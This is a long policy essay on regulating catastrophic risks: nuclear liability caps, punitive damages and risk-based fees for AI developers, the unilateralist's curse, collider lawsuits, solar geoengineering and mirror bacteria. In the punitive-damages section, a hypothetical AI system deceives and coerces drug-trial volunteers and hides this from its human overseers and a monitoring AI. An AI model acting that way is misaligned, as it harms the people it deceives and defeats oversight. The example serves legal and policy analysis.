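The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the liability of US nuclear power producers and required them to insure up to that limit, leaving the public to bear the risk above it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) explains that a government might want such an arrangement because it makes an industry's legal position more predictable and its insurance affordable. The arrangement may also add little to what taxpayers risk, because no government can credibly promise to leave the victims of a major disaster without help.

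A liability cap weakens the firm's incentive to prevent disasters. If the law limited the firm's liability to $10 billion, its expected payment would fall from $5 million to $1 million. The government charged nuclear operators fees for its backing, but it set them by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed figure. Trout observes that the only precaution that could lower an operator's fee was designing a smaller plant.

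The Act relied on safety rules to do what liability no longer did. Weil accepts that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, though he thinks the rules nearly stifled the industry. He rejects the same arrangement for AI because nobody has equivalent safety rules for it.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes collecting damages for a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a much larger harm, the court would add punitive damages equal to the expected loss from the larger harm.

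In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI that monitors it. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average damage of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

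The firm with the $100 trillion hazard has an expected loss of $10 billion, so the award is also $10 billion. The firm has $50 billion and can pay, but it has to pay only if a smaller harm happens first and someone sues over it. Weil's stated goal in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. To achieve that, the court has to set the award at $10 billion divided by the probability of such a suit. The table leaves out the ordinary damages for the smaller harm.

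| Chance of a smaller harm and a successful suit | Award needed | Most the firm can pay | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 20% | $50 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $500 million |

Below 20%, the award exceeds the firm's assets and the judgment-proof problem returns. But even at 1%, the firm's expected payment is $500 million, compared with $5 million under ordinary liability.

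A greater danger also raises the award above the firm's assets. If the chance of the $100 trillion disaster is 1 in 1,000, the award is $100 billion even when a suit is certain. For extinction, counting only the eight billion people now alive at $10 million each, the loss is $80,000 trillion, so the award exceeds $50 billion whenever the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 1.6 million.

### Objections to Weil, and his replies

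American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how large they can be in proportion to ordinary damages. In the drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil replies that punitive damages exist to deter conduct that ordinary damages deter too little, which is the problem here, and that some precedents allow high multiples. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice. Trout thinks such awards might still be unconstitutional, and a statute wouldn't change that.

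The jury would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never occurred. Weil answers that any policy to reduce the risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. The jury would have to ask what the developers should have believed when they deployed the system, since everyone at the trial would know that the worst didn't happen. He adds that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the average award. That is true only if the firm can pay even the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but juries award $100 billion one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average award would be correct, but a firm with $50 billion would pay only $5 billion on average. Trout suspects that companies would respond to such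 erratic verdicts by spending money on good lawyers rather than on safety.

The most damaging objection is that liability will do little to deter developers who are confident that no smaller harm will come before the catastrophe. Weil concedes this, and also that a company might find it cheaper to prevent the small failures than the large one. For instance, it could train a system not to cheat in drug trials without making it any less dangerous when more is at stake. He proposes making the award depend on how much preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk, so that a company gains most from precautions that do both. But a firm facing a $10 billion award would still have a strong incentive to conceal the smaller harm by settling quietly with the victims before anyone investigates.

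Weil doesn't think either failure is likely with AI, but there is less reason for optimism about other technologies. A collider that was going to produce a deadly strangelet would probably not injure a few people first, and an engineered organism might seem harmless until it had spread too far to contain.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers. A developer would pay a risk-based fee in advance for each large training run, and the government would compensate victims if a disaster followed. The firm in the example would pay $10 billion at the start, whether or not any warning came. Shavell makes the general point that a charge based on expected harm, unlike liability, doesn't require the firm to be able to pay for the actual harm.

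The fee's accuracy depends on the risk estimate used to set it. A government agency would judge how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. Trout proposes to pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what the others will say, and she earns more if her answer is more common than people predicted. She can then expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided she expects nearly everyone else to be honest. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the agency could leave out a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee.

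The method rewards people for saying what they believe, but their beliefs may be wrong, so the fee could still be far too low. Trout also suggests basing the fee on the computing power used in training. Unless the fee also varies with precautions, it would have the same fault as charging nuclear plants by their output.

A tax on expected harm can work alongside the courts. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds that the state should use liability as fully as it can, because firms respond to it more efficiently, and add a tax only for harm that would never lead to a suit. Nearly all the harm from a project that might end the world would never lead to a suit, so the tax would have to cover it.

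### Which losses each tool reaches

Ordinary liability gives the firm good reason to be careful about losses up to about $60 billion, which is its own wealth plus the largest insurance policy it could buy. Insurance helps most where the insurer can inspect the firm's precautions. For losses above $60 billion that would still leave courts functioning, punitive damages are useful for technologies that tend to fail on a small scale first, and risk-based fees are useful for those whose dangers experts can estimate. Deterrence is still possible for some losses that are too large to compensate, since no government could pay victims $100 trillion.

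A state can charge a fee even for a risk of extinction, because it collects the money while everyone is still alive. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 million, the expected loss to people now living is $800 million, which the firm could afford. But governments could not compensate anyone after extinction either, as Trout notes, so the fee would not work as insurance. Including Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at the same value per life would raise the fee to $1,000 trillion. If the fee were the only control, a rich enough firm could pay to exceed any limit on acceptable risk.

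To hold a firm to a limit, an authority must be able to refuse the firm no matter how much it offers to pay. Charging a fee requires the same power, since someone has to stop the firms that haven't paid. Whoever accepts the fee also accepts the risk on behalf of everyone who would die in a catastrophe.

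## Deciding who may give permission

A regulator who permits a global-scale action accepts its danger on behalf of billions of people, most of whom will never hear of the application. Hansson argues that people have a right not to face dangers that others create, unless there is a good justification. He thinks a fair exchange can be such a justification. For example, every driver endangers other people on the road, but they all gain from a system that lets them drive. A collider offers no such exchange, because a farmer in Bangladesh runs the same risk as the physicists in Geneva, gets almost none of the benefit, and doesn't expose them to any comparable danger in return.

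Under contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Each person's objection is considered separately, not added to the others. Suppose a vaccine has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If each person's objection is weighed by her own chance of dying, it is worth about $10 at the American rate for valuing risks of death. Nobody could reasonably object if the vaccine protected each person from a greater danger. But the test would give the same answer if the vaccine were certain to kill 8,000 scattered people and nobody knew which. It therefore leaves out what is special about losing everyone, unless each person may also object to the loss of her family and country.

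Some contractualists instead consider the objections of the people who actually die. This protects victims better, but a large road-building programme will almost certainly kill somebody, and that person's objection would outweigh any other person's interest in a shorter journey, so the test, applied strictly, would forbid building roads.

### Everyone's consent, or most people's

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the other eight billion people at risk before releasing his company's next model.

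In medicine, a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström accepts that this kind of consent doesn't work for large projects. Almost nothing that affects many people could go ahead if everyone had a veto. But Hansson would not call an arrangement without individual vetoes informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he calls consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum before anyone builds superintelligence.

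Nobody has the authority to hold such a vote. If a solid majority means 60% of eight billion people and children can't vote, roughly 85% of the world's adults would have to agree. Governments could vote on behalf of their citizens, but the 97 smallest of the United Nations' 193 members form a majority and contain well under a tenth of the world's people. Actual decisions have involved far fewer governments. When CERN built the Large Hadron Collider, it had 20 member states, all European. Johnson notes that each had one vote on CERN's council and that most decisions needed only a simple majority, so eleven governments could commit everyone else.

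The answer would also depend on what voters were told. "Less than a 1 in 50 million chance of disaster" and "up to 120 expected deaths" describe the same bound on the risk from RHIC, the Brookhaven collider, but would probably get different answers. Voters would also need to know how many similar decisions were coming. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI, and puts his own at 2%. Someone might accept 2% for one new model without realising that 35 models at that risk would make extinction more likely than not.

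Future people can't vote, and their interests can differ from those of living voters, who might hurry a technology that could save their own lives even though later generations would lose little by waiting. Before the vote, an official advocate for future people could argue for waiting, but she would be guessing at their wishes, and some of them will exist only if the decision goes well.

Häggström's proposal is still a useful minimum for something as momentous as superintelligence, since it would stop a company from deciding alone. It is less convincing as a sufficient condition, because a majority can't consent for the minority, who are owed a justification. A vote should therefore be required in addition to a limit on the risk.

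### When one optimist is enough

Permission matters less if several people can act without it. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. A wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this kind of mistake is so likely. Suppose N actors can each carry out a harmful act, and each has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. The probability that at least one goes ahead is:

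1 − (1 − p)^N

If any one of 20 actors can take an action alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. With 100 actors it is over 99%. This can happen even when the actors are unselfish and their estimates are right on average, because the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

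"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that actors who could each take the action alone first share their evidence and reasoning. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes it spreads dangerous information. If scientists had accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and were debating whether to publish, they could hardly consult every other laboratory without revealing the discovery.

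An actor can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on her own. Her decision makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against acting, so she should judge the act as if she knew they had. In one version of the model, each of two actors should go ahead only if she estimates the benefit to be larger than about half the typical error in such estimates. With four actors, the estimated benefit should be larger than the full typical error. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision.

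The remaining remedy is to let someone else decide, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest actor decide, would remove the bias towards acting, though a vote is more sensible. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

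A voting rule can also block good projects. If all 20 actors must approve a beneficial project and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 64%. The table applies the formula and its extensions to four rules.

| Rule for 20 actors | Chance of allowing a harmful act | Chance of blocking a beneficial act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 64% | Practically zero |
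| At least 11 must agree | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 90 million |
| At least 15 must agree | Practically zero | 1 in 3,000 |
| All 20 must agree | Practically zero | 64% |

Requiring everyone's consent is the extreme case of the last rule. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial project, somebody would almost certainly block it.

When the harm could be total, a threshold like 15 of 20 makes sense because it puts preventing an irreversible mistake first and still lets nearly all good projects through. But the probabilities in the table hold only if the actors err independently. If there is a 1% chance that all 20 rely on the same flawed safety report, even requiring a unanimous vote would leave about a 1% chance of approving a disaster.

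It is also unclear who should vote. Counting only the votes of those able to act favours enthusiasts, because actors who thought the project was a bad idea may never have developed the means to carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues mention the case for including everyone affected, but leave the question open.

Deferring to the group would sometimes have been a mistake. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among those colleagues would have kept them secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in periods when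 people were too deferential for other reasons.

Cases such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers are a fair defence of dissent in general, but a weak defence of acting alone when the risk is total loss. The historical record can't include a case in which one person's mistake killed everyone. Ellsberg's leak could have done serious damage, but people would have survived to deal with it.

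A national regulator faces the unilateralist's curse whenever other countries could license the same project. If several of them have refused, she should treat that as evidence against her favourable estimate. If she is the first to be asked, she should expect that after a refusal the applicant may turn to a more optimistic regulator elsewhere.

### Assessors with a stake in the answer

Voters and regulators both depend on whoever estimates the danger. The laboratories had chosen the scientists who judged the collider risks, and there was no agreed standard for judging them. Kent worried that people might see the reports as public relations for a decision already made. Brookhaven did little to counter that impression. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the first version of its safety report, long after the team had withdrawn the claim that its bounds left a comfortable margin.

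Johnson found that every major paper used to defend the two colliders had at least one author with ties to a laboratory that stood to benefit. Three CERN theorists wrote one of the papers on RHIC, and CERN was planning an experiment open to the same objection. CERN described a 2003 report as the work of independent scientists, though one of them worked at CERN. For the black-hole question, CERN's five-person panel relied on a paper by one of its own members, who worked at CERN, and a physicist who was about to become a visitor there. Johnson remarks that it would be a huge scandal if a drug company tested its own product this way.

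Defenders of the physicists answer that the physicists love their children too and would hardly risk the planet. This is good evidence of their sincerity, but sincere people can miscalculate even when their own lives are at stake. In the Castle Bravo test, for example, scientists underestimated the bomb's power, and the explosion trapped them in their bunker.

Independent review is hard to arrange in such a small field. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, so most people qualified to check its safety case may need its goodwill. The physicist Francesco Calogero, who criticised the RHIC assessments, thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid associating them with his views. An authority could avoid some of these problems by choosing and paying the reviewers itself, and by recruiting astronomers, statisticians and risk analysts to check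 the parts they understand. It could also pay for a red team, as Calogero proposed, since few physicists have a career reason to spend a year attacking a colleague's safety argument. The reviewers should publish their disagreements and apply a risk limit that somebody else has already set.

### The collider lawsuits

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider also went to court. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner filed suit in Hawaii against CERN and several American agencies. Besides strangelets and black holes, they feared that the collider might produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that might start another runaway reaction.

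No law dealt with experiments that might end the world, so the plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) relied on a statute that requires an environmental impact statement for "major Federal actions". Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered how much of the Large Hadron Collider the American government had paid for and how much control it had over the project. It had contributed $531 million of $5.84 billion, or about 9%, and had only a non-voting observer at CERN. Earlier courts had found 10% too little, so she dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. She accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but said that Congress hadn't passed the statute to let that debate proceed in federal court, and quoted an earlier ruling that policy disagreements belong in the political process. Even if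 the plaintiffs had won, American participation would only have paused while officials wrote the impact statement.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on different grounds in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). To sue, a plaintiff must show a credible threat of injury, caused by the defendant, that a ruling could prevent. The court held that Wagner had shown at most a "speculative fear of future harm". A ruling in his favour would also have changed nothing, because the American government didn't control the collider and CERN wasn't a party to the case, since nobody had properly served it with the lawsuit.

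According to Tan, a law-review editor, the government had also argued that Sancho faced no injury particular to him, because the collider could affect him only by destroying the whole world. Under that argument, someone could sue over a danger to his house but not over the same danger to every house on Earth. The requirement of a credible threat is easier to defend, since courts can't hear every alarming claim. But it puts the burden of proof on the objector, and a judge could easily see a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as speculative, despite its 8,000 expected deaths. The requirement also affects harms that build up gradually. According to E&E News' *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge to Trump energy orders*, the same appeals court found the link between three presidential orders promoting fossil fuels and young people's injuries "too speculative" for a lawsuit.

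European plaintiffs were also unsuccessful. Switzerland had granted CERN immunity by treaty, so a Swiss court dismissed a suit. CERN's treaties require it to provide a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration, but largely let CERN choose the form. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a short e-mail without giving reasons. A German plaintiff tried to make her government use its vote at CERN to stop full-power operation. This was perhaps the most promising approach, because the German government had a say in CERN's decisions. She had not succeeded by early 2009, when her appeal was before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

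Courts can stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt. In 1946 an American appeals court considered whether to halt coal mining that might cause a landslide onto a railway. The lower court had refused, because a slide would kill someone only if it coincided with a passing train. The appeals court reversed that decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Nobody could apply those words literally, since almost any mine or railway puts somebody's life at risk, but the case shows that a court can grant a request to stop an activity even when the probability of harm is low.

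A judge hearing a case about a collider's safety would still be unable to follow the physics. Johnson proposes that she instead examine the people and the argument, asking how new the theory is, how many assumptions the safety case makes, and whether doubters feel free to speak. A judge can also notice that safety arguments keep being replaced, even if she can't understand them. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators couldn't make black holes, but by 2001 some theories implied that CERN's new collider could. Physicists then argued that the black holes would evaporate, until a leading theorist questioned this in 2004 and CERN stopped relying on it. Unlike an outside reviewer, a judge can order witnesses to testify and laboratories to hand over documents.

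The weakness of Johnson's method is that it would flag most frontier research, because most of it is new, complicated and done by people with careers at stake. His questions are better for deciding when a project needs outside review than for deciding when to stop it. Courts would be more useful if they had a standard to enforce. Johnson observes that if a world accelerator agency had set binding safety rules and the collider had broken one, an injunction would have been easy to get.

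### Who should set the standard

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study catastrophic risk, argue that a small, unrepresentative group has too much influence over how people define and respond to existential risks. They criticise the field's most influential approach for building in contested values, such as the importance of a vast technological future, and want its policy recommendations to go through democratic decision-making. Their criticism also applies to permits, because whether to count 10¹⁶ future lives, how much extra weight to give the worst outcome and who bears the burden of proof are questions of value. Physicists and economists have no special authority to answer them for everyone.

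Critics of public control worry that a vote may take years while patients die or a less careful rival goes ahead. They also worry that voters may know little about the subject and might be no more cautious than experts. Kent found no sign that readers objected when an American magazine published Compton's three-in-a-million figure in 1959.

These are strong reasons against holding a referendum on every application, but they matter less if the public sets the rules beforehand. A legislature could set the limit on acceptable risk and the burden of proof, and independent experts could then judge whether each project complies. The legislature could first consult a citizens' assembly, perhaps a few hundred people chosen by lot who spend several months hearing evidence and questioning both sides. Its members would have time to learn what most voters never will, though people in other countries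 would still have no say.

A treaty could require approval from a large majority of governments for any action that risks total catastrophe. Governments that wanted to go ahead might refuse to join, and secret projects would escape review, as the first atomic bomb test would have. Until such a treaty exists, a national regulator can publish each application, invite objections from abroad, and treat a well-supported objection from another government as a reason to wait for further review.

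## Solar geoengineering, mirror bacteria and advanced AI as test cases

In late 2026, a regulator might be asked to approve any of three global-scale actions: cooling the planet with reflective particles, building bacteria from mirror-image molecules, or training a more capable AI system. Nobody has yet cooled the planet on purpose or built a mirror bacterium, so refusing either request would prevent something that hasn't begun. AI companies are already developing more capable systems, and in Europe and the United States they don't need a licence to train the next one.

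### How particles in the stratosphere would cool the Earth

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a small part of incoming sunlight back into space. In the version scientists understand best, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide or reflective particles (aerosols) into the stratosphere, above the weather. Volcanic eruptions sometimes have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) cites engineering estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion a year for a full-scale programme and puts the cost of dealing with climate change by other means at around $1 trillion a year.

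The aerosols do not reduce the carbon dioxide that causes the warming, so the oceans would keep acidifying. Aerosols fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so someone would have to keep spraying. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) warns that nobody starting a programme would know how long it had to last, and that it could be many decades or even centuries.

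Spraying in only one hemisphere, or only near the equator, could shift tropical rainfall and ruin harvests. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, looked for ways such side effects could cause a global catastrophe by themselves. They found none that seemed able to, though they would not rule one out. They worry more about what would happen if the spraying stopped.

### Termination shock

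Suddenly ending a large solar geoengineering programme would expose the world to all the warming it had masked. In *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, McCusker, Armour and colleagues (2014) simulated a programme that begins in 2035, returns temperatures to roughly their late twentieth-century level while emissions keep rising steeply, and ends abruptly in 2060. The world then warms by 1.16°C a decade for twenty years, about six times the rate observed since 1975. Within thirty years it is nearly 4°C hotter, whereas without the programme it would have warmed by less than 2°C over the same period.

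This scenario is close to a worst case, because emissions are very high and nobody ever resumes the spraying. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) describes a programme that holds warming at 1.5°C. If the programme ends permanently, temperatures rebound over about a decade, but a one-year interruption loses only about 20% of the cooling, which soon returns once spraying resumes.

A termination shock does extra damage because the same warming arrives much faster than it would have without the programme. In one study that SRM360 cites, species would have to migrate almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate. The world would end up hotter than without the programme only if the programme had encouraged people to emit more.

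### How likely is a sudden stop?

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, complained that researchers had modelled the damage from a termination shock in detail but had hardly asked how likely one was. In their analysis, a shock can happen only if the programme is masking a lot of warming, stops suddenly and stays off for many months. About 92% of the aerosols would remain a month after the last flight and more than half after eight months, and the oceans warm slowly. Anyone with spare aircraft could therefore resume the programme within a few months, before temperatures had risen much.

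Parker and Irvine then asked what could prevent a restart. Terrorists would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields. An economic collapse would have to cut world output by more than 90% before the programme cost over 1% of the twenty largest economies' remaining output. (The Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%.) A government that wanted to end the programme would have to stop every other capable government from continuing it. They conclude that a few fairly simple policies, such as keeping backup equipment, would protect the system against all but the most extreme catastrophes.

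Tang and Kemp reply that governments often fail to do things they can easily afford. Three billion extra doses of Covid vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. They also point to disasters that could disable a programme and its backups at the same time. An extreme solar storm could ground aircraft around the world and cut off electricity and satellite navigation for months or even years. Published estimates of its probability range from 0.46% to 20.3% over about a decade. Tang and Kemp also cite a model in which the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year.

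Spare aircraft in five countries are a good defence against an earthquake or a coup but a poor one against a solar storm, which could disrupt the electricity and navigation they all need. Parker and Irvine partly accept this, since they exclude global nuclear war and unprecedented pandemics from their reassurance. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much warming a programme would be masking when disaster struck. Parker and Irvine think a modest programme could be useful, while Tang and Kemp expect governments to turn to aerosols in an emergency, when there is a great deal of warming to mask.

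Nobody has a good estimate of the overall probability. Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5% chance each year that a programme ends and never restarts, which comes to 22% over fifty years. The nuclear war estimate would come to 36% over the same period, though some of those wars might leave a country able to resume the programme.

A slow exit would avoid the shock but take decades. Parker and Irvine calculate that keeping the extra warming to 0.2°C a decade would require fifty years for each degree masked. The Royal Society reports that current policies would lead to a peak of about 3.1°C this century. Holding that to 1.5°C would mean masking 1.6°C, so a careful exit would take eighty years unless people removed enough carbon dioxide to shorten it. With a 0.5% yearly chance of failure, about a third of such exits would end abruptly, though a late failure would do less harm than an early one.

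### The climate without aerosols

A regulator who refuses solar geoengineering leaves the warming as it is. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a United Nations Environment Programme range of 2.2 to 3.6°C for peak warming this century, and the fat tail of Weitzman's probability distribution extends well beyond that. Refusal could therefore also end in catastrophe, so a strict precautionary rule would forbid both using solar geoengineering and refusing it.

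Hartzmark and Shue compare the two in an economic model. In the model, termination permanently lowers productivity, by as much as 12.5% if it happens when carbon dioxide has reached 800 parts per million, nearly twice today's level, and the renewed warming does further damage. People are still better off with geoengineering in the main case and in a range of others. They can be worse off with it if termination is very likely and does substantial damage even at moderate levels of carbon dioxide.

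This is a useful answer to the claim that termination risk alone rules out the technology. But the model's losses are economic, so it remains unclear how to weigh a termination shock that follows a nuclear war. Parker and Irvine mention an argument that the rebound could make survival so much harder that a disaster would end in extinction. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, the mere prospect of geoengineering also lowers the best carbon tax by about 3.4%, and once spraying begins, it holds back research on carbon removal until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million.

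### A programme small enough to stop

Solar geoengineering can begin on a scale small enough to stop safely. About half of the rebound in temperature occurs within ten years of stopping, so suddenly ending 0.4°C of cooling would cause about 0.2°C of warming in the next decade. Parker and Irvine suggest that scientists could study a programme that cools the planet by a few tenths of a degree and switch it off if it did unacceptable harm.

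But the harm might not be detectable, because the climate varies naturally, especially from one region to another. The Royal Society warns that it might take decades to detect the effect on surface temperatures with confidence. A programme small enough to stop may therefore be too small to reveal much about regional rainfall. Each stage would have to last for decades, and the regulator would still depend on climate models, which are least reliable about regional changes.

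Liability has the same weakness. A farmer whose monsoon failed would have to prove that aerosols, rather than chance, had caused the failure. Governments could instead finance a fund in advance that pays out whenever rainfall drops below an agreed level, whatever the cause, but no fund could cover a termination shock that damaged most of the world's harvests at once.

### Who controls the thermostat

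Weitzman called solar geoengineering a "free-driver" problem. Countries tend to leave the expense of cutting emissions to others, but aerosols are so cheap that whoever wants the most cooling could set the temperature for everyone. The unilateralist's curse applies, since the most optimistic government would decide. However, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Hartzmark and Shue think sanctions might not deter a country facing millions of deaths from heat or flooding, and that its threat to act could push others into a joint programme.

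The spare capacity that makes termination less likely also makes unilateral action easier. If ten countries could restart a programme, any of them could also start one, or spray more than the others had agreed to. Another drawback, which Parker and Irvine acknowledge, is that people harmed by the programme might be unable to end it, particularly if they were poor.

According to Hartzmark and Shue, an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council recommended in 2023 that governments prohibit the development of solar geoengineering and restrict outdoor experiments. Germany's environment agency recommended an international non-use agreement in 2025, and Mexico has announced measures to prohibit experiments. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement is a campaign with a similar aim.

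Research and investment in solar geoengineering are growing. According to the Royal Society, two public funders, the Natural Environment Research Council and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, have put Britain at the forefront. The Planetary Security Initiative's *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026) describes the growing influence of private actors. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) covers a private gathering of researchers, advocates and funders. According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), states and companies are increasingly seeking a strategic advantage while governance lags behind.

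A ban on outdoor experiments would stop a company from gradually moving from tests to deployment, but it would also leave a desperate government knowing less about what aerosols would do. Hartzmark and Shue argue that people who expect a catastrophe should want more research, because a country suffering from the heat will decide against using aerosols only if it learns that they would hurt it more than warming would.

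On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably allow research, including small outdoor experiments that don't measurably change the climate. She might later consider cooling of a few tenths of a degree under an agreement among many governments. Anything larger should wait until several countries have backups that could survive the same disaster and there is a credible plan to bring carbon dioxide down.

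### Bacteria that nothing else can recognise

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. The two forms are chemically identical but cannot be laid exactly on top of each other (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Life on Earth consistently uses one form of its main building blocks, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. No mirror bacterium exists, but scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next ten to thirty years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND.

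The main warning came from 38 scientists, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) argued that mirror bacteria might escape the controls that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and break them down with enzymes that fit those shapes. Mirror molecules would fit badly, so many human, animal and plant defences might respond weakly or not at all. The viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria also depend on molecular fit and might leave mirror bacteria alone. In the worst case, lethal infections would spread through many species, and nobody could remove the organism from the wild.

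Most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues point out that some nutrients have no handedness, so an escaped strain might still find enough to live on. They cannot show how well it would grow or compete, because nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. The danger still passes Shue's test for a plausible mechanism better than most imagined catastrophes do, because biologists understand why the defences might fail and progress in the laboratory is slowly bringing the necessary conditions closer.

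The probability of disaster is unknown, but a regulator may not need a precise figure. Suppose she gives the warning only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and thinks that if it is right, a laboratory that built the organism would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing human extinction. The total risk is then 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive. At the American value of a statistical life, the organism would need to bring benefits worth $8 trillion to offset that.

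Nobody has suggested that living mirror cells are needed for any benefit of that size. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that mirror-image molecules could help scientists find more effective medicines. But chemists can make these molecules without making anything alive, so a ban on mirror organisms would lose little of this benefit.

Scientists cannot safely test living mirror bacteria in stages, because the first cell would already be hazardous and a single escape might be irreversible. Adamala and colleagues therefore oppose creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Scientists can look for such evidence without a living mirror organism, for instance by studying how immune defences respond to individual mirror molecules. Similarly, physicists at Oak Ridge measured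 the nitrogen reaction without exploding a bomb.

Liability would add almost nothing, since no laboratory could pay and there might be no smaller accident first.

### Agreeing on a line before anyone reaches it

Many of the scientists closest to mirror-life research want limits on it. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea. In 2026, Cara found some scientists pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Glickstein wrote his guide to give policymakers a shared starting point, and he describes the policy discussion as still emerging.

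Ireland reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might expect. One difficulty is deciding which research to forbid. Some work on mirror molecules is medically useful but also brings a mirror cell closer, so a rule that stops research too early would prevent the development of some medicines. A rule that forbids only the finished organism would let laboratories come within a few steps of making it, and one careless or overconfident team could then complete those steps.

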